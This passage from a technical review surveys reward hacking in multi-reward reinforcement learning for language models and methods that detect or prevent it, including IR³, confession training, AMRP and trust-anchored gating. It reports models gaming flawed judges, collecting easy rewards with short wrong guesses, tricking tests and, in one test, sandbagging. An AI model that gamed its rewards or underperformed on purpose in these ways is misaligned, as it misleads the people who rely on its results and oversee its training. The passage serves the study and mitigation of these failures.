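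$$r_i = r^* + b + e_i, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i = r^* + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e_i$$

With enough judges, the last term averages out, but $b$ does not shrink. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that $b$ does not make the judges disagree either, so their disagreement cannot be used to detect it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as the ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the best one for the judges' average reward, which is the true optimum only if that average is unbiased.

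Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced hacking compared with single models but did not eliminate it, because the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Their average reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it still rose while accuracy fell, as it had with one judge. Choosing judges from different companies may help less than it once did, since *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that different companies' models make increasingly similar mistakes.

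Reward components measure different properties of a response, whereas the members of an ensemble all estimate the same quantity. But if one language model scores ten rubric items and is biased towards a confident tone, a confident response can score too high on all ten. An overestimate of 0.1 per item adds 1 point to the sum, and someone inspecting the components would see ten good scores.

A second reward helps most when it measures something the first one omits. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, an image generator trained only on GenEval, which checks that an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, produced the objects but simplified or dropped the background. Adding a reward based on human preferences restored richer scenes. Hacking became milder and started later, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so the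 researchers recommend stopping early.

Slower learning may explain part of the delay. In the same number of iterations, one model reached a GenEval score of 0.976 when trained on that reward alone and 0.924 when trained on three rewards. A penalty for moving away from the original model only slowed hacking, because models trained with and without the penalty showed similar shortcuts at similar rewards. Comparing one-reward and two-reward models at equal GenEval scores would test whether the second reward does more than slow the model's learning.

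### Separating a clean reward from a hacked one after training

Developers can also look for the bad component after a model has learned to exploit it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, need only sample responses from the model before and after reward training. Their method has four steps:

1. It trains a new reward network to pick out the trained model's response from a set in which the other four come from the original model. The network has to learn what the training favoured.
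2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a small number of active features, splits the reconstructed reward into a sum $\sum_i \omega_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its effect on the reward.
3. Using 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, the method flags every feature that raises the reward on those examples by at least two standard deviations more than usual.
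4. The flagged features form a hacked reward, $R_{\text{hack}}$, and the rest form a clean one, $R_{\text{clean}}$.

The developers can then retrain the model on $R_{\text{clean}}$ alone, or on $R_{\text{clean}} - \eta R_{\text{hack}}$, which penalises the hacked features. They can also limit the average hacked reward with a learned penalty, like the one for the shock limit. The option that needs the least compute is to sample several responses, keep those with a high clean reward and a low hacked one, and train the model to imitate them.

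Beigi and colleagues checked the first step on five known reward models. The reconstructed rewards ranked responses much as the originals did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. They then tested the repairs on models that had learned to exploit a proxy reward or to refuse too often:

| Training | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
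|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Clean reward only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalty on hacked features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Limit on hacked reward | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Imitating clean responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The "true" reward in the first two columns is a known function in a synthetic test, so those columns show recovery from a flaw the researchers introduced. The refusal results are closer to a practical problem, and they are encouraging because the model refused fewer harmless requests without accepting more harmful ones.

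The method relies on the hacked examples to identify bad features, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these examples requires some prior idea of what the hacking looks like. The method also can't restore a goal that the original reward left out. If the reward didn't include factual accuracy, for example, removing the features for padding would not add a feature for accuracy.

### A separate reward for honesty

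In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method that gives a second output its own reward, whereas the methods so far improve the reward for a single output. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the answer's reward. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. If honesty were instead one part of the answer's score, high marks on the other parts could make up for a lie.

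The confession judge can make mistakes too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models will still tend to confess because telling the truth is easier than constructing a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating maximises the reward for the answer. If a false confession would fool the confession judge half the time, an honest one still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show how it tricked the tests.

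A test of this used a deliberately weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The tasks required sentences of exact lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting wrong answers as training went on. Confession accuracy, scored by the same weak judge, rose to nearly 100%. This is good evidence that two rewards can differ in how easily a model exploits them even when they share a flawed judge.

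In a later run, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after training, using several kinds of bad behaviour that were not part of the training. When the bad behaviour had occurred, the trained model more often reported that it had failed an objective because of it, while the untrained model more often expressed uncertainty. When the behaviour had not occurred, training made little difference. Confessions appeared to get worse only in a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid a consequence such as not being deployed. This was mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without giving the reason.

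Confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, and models confess less reliably when they are confused than when they break a rule on purpose. Missing goals also remain a problem because, as Barak and colleagues note, a model may answer every question in the confession honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

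## Reward hacking caused by the combination rule

Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a correct answer, 1 for following the required format and 1 for staying within a length limit. A short, well-formatted guess that is wrong scores 2, while a correct answer that breaks the format and runs too long scores 1. Each reward measures what it should and none is missing, but the wrong answer gets the higher total.

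A model can raise its total score quickly by collecting the two easy points and giving up on the third, which requires a correct answer and is hard to earn. A model that could always meet all three criteria would score 3 and have no reason to guess.

### How the easy rewards take over

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded this kind of reward hacking in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems, with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses also became much shorter.

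The model had an incentive to shorten its responses because doing so earned both easy rewards, for length and format. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped. A model that was still reasoning then had not closed its answer tags, so it lost the format reward too.

The failure also reinforced itself, because GRPO can learn about accuracy only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If all problems were equally hard, a group of eight responses would have no correct answer 9% of the time at the earlier accuracy and 47% of the time at the later one. In those groups, only format and length could affect the advantages.

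The same thing can happen with other rewards. Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations. In one case, the correct answer was Rob Davies. The model cited the passage that named him, but its answer described a government department instead.

### A proof for two rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that this failure is unavoidable in a simple model. The model has a main reward, such as correctness, and an easy reward, such as brevity, each either 0 or 1. For a single prompt, the agent can take a shortcut, make a proper attempt or do something that earns neither reward.

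The shortcut always earns the easy reward. With probability $\eta$ it happens to earn the main reward too, as when a bare guess is right. The attempt also earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns the main reward alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing with probability $1-\rho$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Shortcut | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
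| Both rewards | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main reward only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Easy reward only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |

An aggregation rule $f$ is symmetric if swapping the two scores never changes the result, so $f(1,0) = f(0,1)$. A weighted sum is symmetric only if its weights are equal. The theorem also requires that a higher score never lowers the result and that earning one reward gives a higher result than earning none. The last condition excludes the minimum and the product, which give 0 unless the agent earns both rewards.

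The two actions differ only when they do not earn both rewards, which happens with probability $1-\eta$. The shortcut then receives $f(0,1)$ for certain, while the attempt receives $f(1,0)$ with probability $\rho$ and $f(0,0)$ otherwise. Because $f(0,1) = f(1,0)$, the shortcut's expected reward is higher by

$$(1-\eta)\big[f(1,0) - \rho f(1,0) - (1-\rho) f(0,0)\big] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

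For the equal-weight sum in the example, the gap is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The shortcut has an expected total of 1.1 and the attempt has 1.01, even though the attempt earns the main reward 91% of the time and the shortcut earns it only 10% of the time.

According to the theorem, if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, regardless of the starting probabilities or how small the gap is. This assumes that every update equals its average, with no sampling noise. In the proof, the shortcut's average advantage is always higher than the attempt's because raising a response's own reward never lowers its normalised advantage.

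The decline can come late. Li and colleagues simulated an agent that initially chose the attempt 45% of the time and the shortcut 5% of the time. The attempt became more likely at first, because both actions did better than the useless one, but after about 10,000 updates the agent took the shortcut 99% of the time. If the designers' true reward is 0.9 times the main reward plus 0.1 times the easy one, the agent ends with a true reward of 0.19, while always making the attempt would earn 0.83.

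Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how much the designers value each reward. If they value both equally, the shortcut is the right choice. If their true weights are $w_P$ for the main reward and $w_A$ for the easy one, the shortcut is reward hacking when $\rho\, w_P > w_A$.

The model's biggest omission is that the agent can't get better at the task, because $\eta$ and $\rho$ never change. A language model can become more accurate during training, or find solutions that are both short and correct. If $\rho$ reached 1, the two actions would have equal expected rewards, and the one that was more likely at the start would take over. The model also reduces a whole response to one choice and treats each prompt separately, whereas training a language model on one prompt affects its responses to others. The theorem describes what happens if training never ends. In one simulation with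 $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.8$, the shortcut needed a million updates to take over, so a real run might end first.

### The same failure in language models

Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for correct answers and for responses under 200 tokens. In another test, they replaced the brevity reward with one for giving a negative number as the answer. The negative-number reward imitates a flaw in a grader, so only the brevity test shows what can go wrong when both rewards are sensible. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B after 500 steps. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four responses is correct.

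| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Trust-anchored gating (TAG) | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

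The untrained model's score is low partly because responses were limited to 512 tokens, so many probably stopped before reaching an answer. Correctness-only training is therefore the better baseline. Adding a reward for brevity lowered the pass@4 score by about two thirds relative to that baseline. When asked for the remainder of $46^{925}$ divided by 21, which is 4, a smaller model trained on the sum of the rewards replied with only a boxed 1.

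The result was similar for programming. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.593 after training on correctness alone, but 0.350 when the researchers added an equal reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. That is below the untrained model's score of 0.459.

The damage was smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which had a looser limit of 512 tokens. It switched to bare answers early, recovered and then fluctuated, ending with 82% of the accuracy of correctness-only training. With the negative-answer reward, however, its accuracy stayed close to that baseline for most of training and then fell to 6% of it.

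### Larger weights on the hard reward

The obvious remedy is to give the main reward more weight. In the two-reward example, if the main reward has weight $w$ and the easy one has weight 1, the combined reward is $0.1w + 1$ for the shortcut and $0.91w + 0.1$ for the attempt. The attempt is better once $w$ exceeds 1.11. In general the threshold is $1/\rho$, so harder problems need larger weights.

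GRPO's normalisation makes this remedy unreliable. When every response in a group gets the same main reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the easy reward's weight. If none of eight responses is correct and two are short, the short ones get an advantage of 1.73 whether that weight is 1 or 0.001. In Li and colleagues' simulations with $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the shortcut won even when the main reward had 1,000 times the weight.

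Changing the reward weights gave mixed results in experiments with language models. In the table above, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept Qwen3-4B from hacking the negative-answer reward but not the brevity reward. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, almost all answers eventually became negative at every weight tested for the negative-answer reward, from 0.1 to 0.5. Yuan and colleagues doubled the weight on accuracy relative to format and length, which raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%, still below the untrained model's 55.9%.

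Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would keep the weights effective. In the two-reward model, Dr. GRPO chooses the attempt whenever the weight ratio exceeds $1/\rho$. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on language models only with equal weights, and it failed, so it is unclear how well it would work with unequal weights.

### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

Instead of making the easy reward smaller, developers can withhold it from responses that fail the main task. Liu and colleagues tested this in their GDPO paper by giving the length reward only to answers that were both correct and within 4,000 tokens. A wrong answer now scores 0, a long correct one scores 1 and a short correct one scores 2. These are DeepSeek-R1-7B's averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

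| Training | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO, conditioned, length weight 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO, conditioned, length weight 0.25 | 71.2% | 13.8% |

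Conditioning the reward mostly prevented the early fall in correctness. It also made adjusting the weights more effective. As the researchers lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily, whereas with the ordinary reward, moderate changes in the weight had barely affected it. Accuracy improved, but more responses exceeded the limit.

Liu and colleagues' condition switches the extra reward on or off. A gradual version appears in Verma's book *What Broke & Why*, for an agent that answers questions by searching:

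$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{grounding} + \text{cost} + \text{redundancy} + \text{action penalty})$$

Here $F_1$ measures how well the answer matches the reference, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The terms in brackets have a weight of 0% when $F_1 = 0$, 31% when it is 0.5 and 73% when it is 1. Verma reports that this fixed an agent that a plain sum had broken. As a side effect, the formula also removes any penalty for wasteful searching when the answer is completely wrong.

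Taking the minimum of the rewards also withholds the easy reward from wrong answers, but it failed in Li and colleagues' brevity test because a long correct answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one. A model whose correct answers are nearly all long can score higher by giving short guesses, some of which will be right. A conditioned reward has to still reward success on the main task when the easy criterion is not met.

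### Weights that adapt during training

Conditioning requires developers to decide which reward comes first. Yuan and colleagues' method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), instead adjusts the weights according to how each reward is progressing. For each reward $i$ it tracks a running mean $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. It then computes three factors:

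$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}, \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, and softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, is a smooth function that is always positive. The factors are large for rewards that are behind the others, unstable or not improving. AMRP multiplies the three together and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

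Suppose the accuracy reward averages 0.2, the format and length rewards each average 0.9, and none of these averages has changed recently. If all three rewards are yes-or-no, the paper's settings for mathematics give accuracy a weight of 2.73 and the other two a weight of 0.14 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length now scores 2.73, and a wrong answer that satisfies both scores 0.27.

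The results below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with every score out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GDPO with AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
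| PPO with AMRP | 57.8 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

AMRP raised accuracy under all three algorithms, but under GRPO and GDPO it also lowered the format and length scores considerably. The plain average of GRPO's three scores fell from 75.4 with equal weights to 66.8 with AMRP, so AMRP is better only if accuracy matters more than the other two. AMRP favours whichever reward is behind, regardless of its importance. In this task that reward was accuracy, which mattered most.

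These are single runs, and 60.7 was the best result among the settings the researchers tried. The others ranged from 54.5 to 59.1, and the lowest was slightly below the untrained model. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AMRP prevents the large loss of accuracy than that it improves on the untrained model. AMRP also does not remove the normalisation problem, because normalisation still restores the format and length rewards to full strength in a group with no correct answers. AMRP may work by keeping correct answers common enough that such groups are rare.

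### Electing an anchor

Li and colleagues' method, trust-anchored gating (TAG), first chooses the reward that should have priority and then makes the others depend on it:

1. Starting from the same model, train a separate copy on each reward alone for 300 steps.
2. Measure how far each copy has moved from the original.
3. Choose the reward whose copy moved least as the anchor, and discard the copies.
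4. Train the original model on a combined reward that pays for the others only when the anchor is satisfied.

The election is based on the idea that a model exploiting a shortcut usually writes responses it would almost never have written before. The second step therefore samples responses from the trained copy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability over their tokens. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The forward version samples from the original model instead, so it rarely includes the new behaviour. If training replaces 5% of responses with something new and leaves the rest unchanged, the forward version cannot exceed 0.051, however strange the new responses are.

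On Qwen3-4B, the reverse divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, so correctness won the election. With the forward divergence, brevity would have won. With the reverse divergence, correctness won in every setting the researchers tested.

With an anchor $R_P$ and one other reward $R_A$, the combined reward is

$$f(R_P, R_A) = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a response scores 1 for earning both rewards, 0.5 for the anchor alone and 0 otherwise. In the two-reward example, the expected reward is now 0.1 for the shortcut and 0.505 for the attempt. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the attempt for any positive $\lambda$ and $\rho$, provided $\eta$ is below 1.

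These scores are exactly half those from Liu and colleagues' conditioned length reward, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the difference. The election is therefore the main new part of TAG. Strict lexicographic priority uses the second reward only to break ties, but TAG and the conditioned length reward can also favour shorter answers that are somewhat less likely to be correct.

In the brevity test, TAG reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the equal-weight sum. Its responses were 44% shorter than those from correctness-only training, but it scored about 5 percentage points lower. On Qwen3-1.7B, 39% of responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after correctness-only training. Single-attempt accuracy fell only from 31.0% to 28.2%, so most of the extra short, wrong responses seem to have replaced long, wrong ones.

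Choosing the wrong anchor would make the failure worse than it is with a plain sum. If brevity were the anchor, a long correct answer would score 0 and a short wrong answer would score 0.5. In the example, the expected reward would be 0.55 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the attempt. This gap is much larger than with the plain sum, where the expected rewards are 1.1 and 1.01.

The election could choose the shortcut reward as the anchor if the original model already took the shortcut often, because learning to take it every time would then require little change. One programming test came close to this condition, with 64% of the untrained Qwen3-1.7B's programs already earning the easy reward by exiting within 3 milliseconds. The election still chose correctness by a wide margin. A legitimate reward could also lose because it requires a large change, such as teaching a model to refuse requests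 it used to accept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the true goal. Developers who already know which reward matters most can name it as the anchor and skip the election.

### Why separate normalisation helps in some tests and fails in others

Liu et al. and Ichihara et al. found that normalising each reward separately helps, but in Li et al.'s brevity test MO-GRPO did no better than the plain sum. In Yuan et al.'s results with equal weights, GDPO was 15 points more accurate than GRPO but 3 points less accurate than the untrained model.

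Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues mainly ask whether GDPO beats GRPO on the same rewards, while Li and colleagues ask how much accuracy a method loses compared with training on correctness alone. A method can beat GRPO and still lose accuracy by Li and colleagues' measure. On AIME, GDPO kept more accuracy than GRPO but left all three models slightly or clearly below their untrained scores.

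The tasks also differed in how easily one response could earn both rewards. On the MATH benchmark, the untrained DeepSeek-R1-7B was correct 93.6% of the time and within Liu and colleagues' limit of 4,000 tokens 74% of the time, so at least two thirds of its responses met both criteria. With Li and colleagues' limit of 200 tokens, only 0.3% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's responses met both. This difference also matters in the two-reward model. With $\rho = 0.9$ and groups of eight, MO-GRPO ended with the shortcut when $\eta$ was 0.1 but kept to the attempt when $\eta$ was 0.2. GRPO ended with the shortcut in both cases.

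Ichihara and colleagues were correcting a mismatch in the rewards' variance, not their difficulty. That mismatch was smaller for Li and colleagues, whose rewards were all 0 or 1. A graded translation score also usually differs between responses, so the model can learn from it in most groups. A yes-or-no correctness reward provides no learning signal when every response in a group is wrong, even after normalisation.

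In the tool-calling task, correctness, the main reward, may not have been slower to learn than format. *SAW* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on ToolRL, the setup that Liu and colleagues followed, and found that correctness levelled off early while format was still changing. GDPO's success on this task is therefore only weak evidence about cases where the main reward is harder to learn.

Li and colleagues did not test GDPO itself, which adds a second normalisation across the batch. That step rescales all the advantages together without changing the balance between rewards, so it would probably not have prevented the failure. Training with GDPO while lowering the length limit from 4,000 tokens towards 200 would test this.
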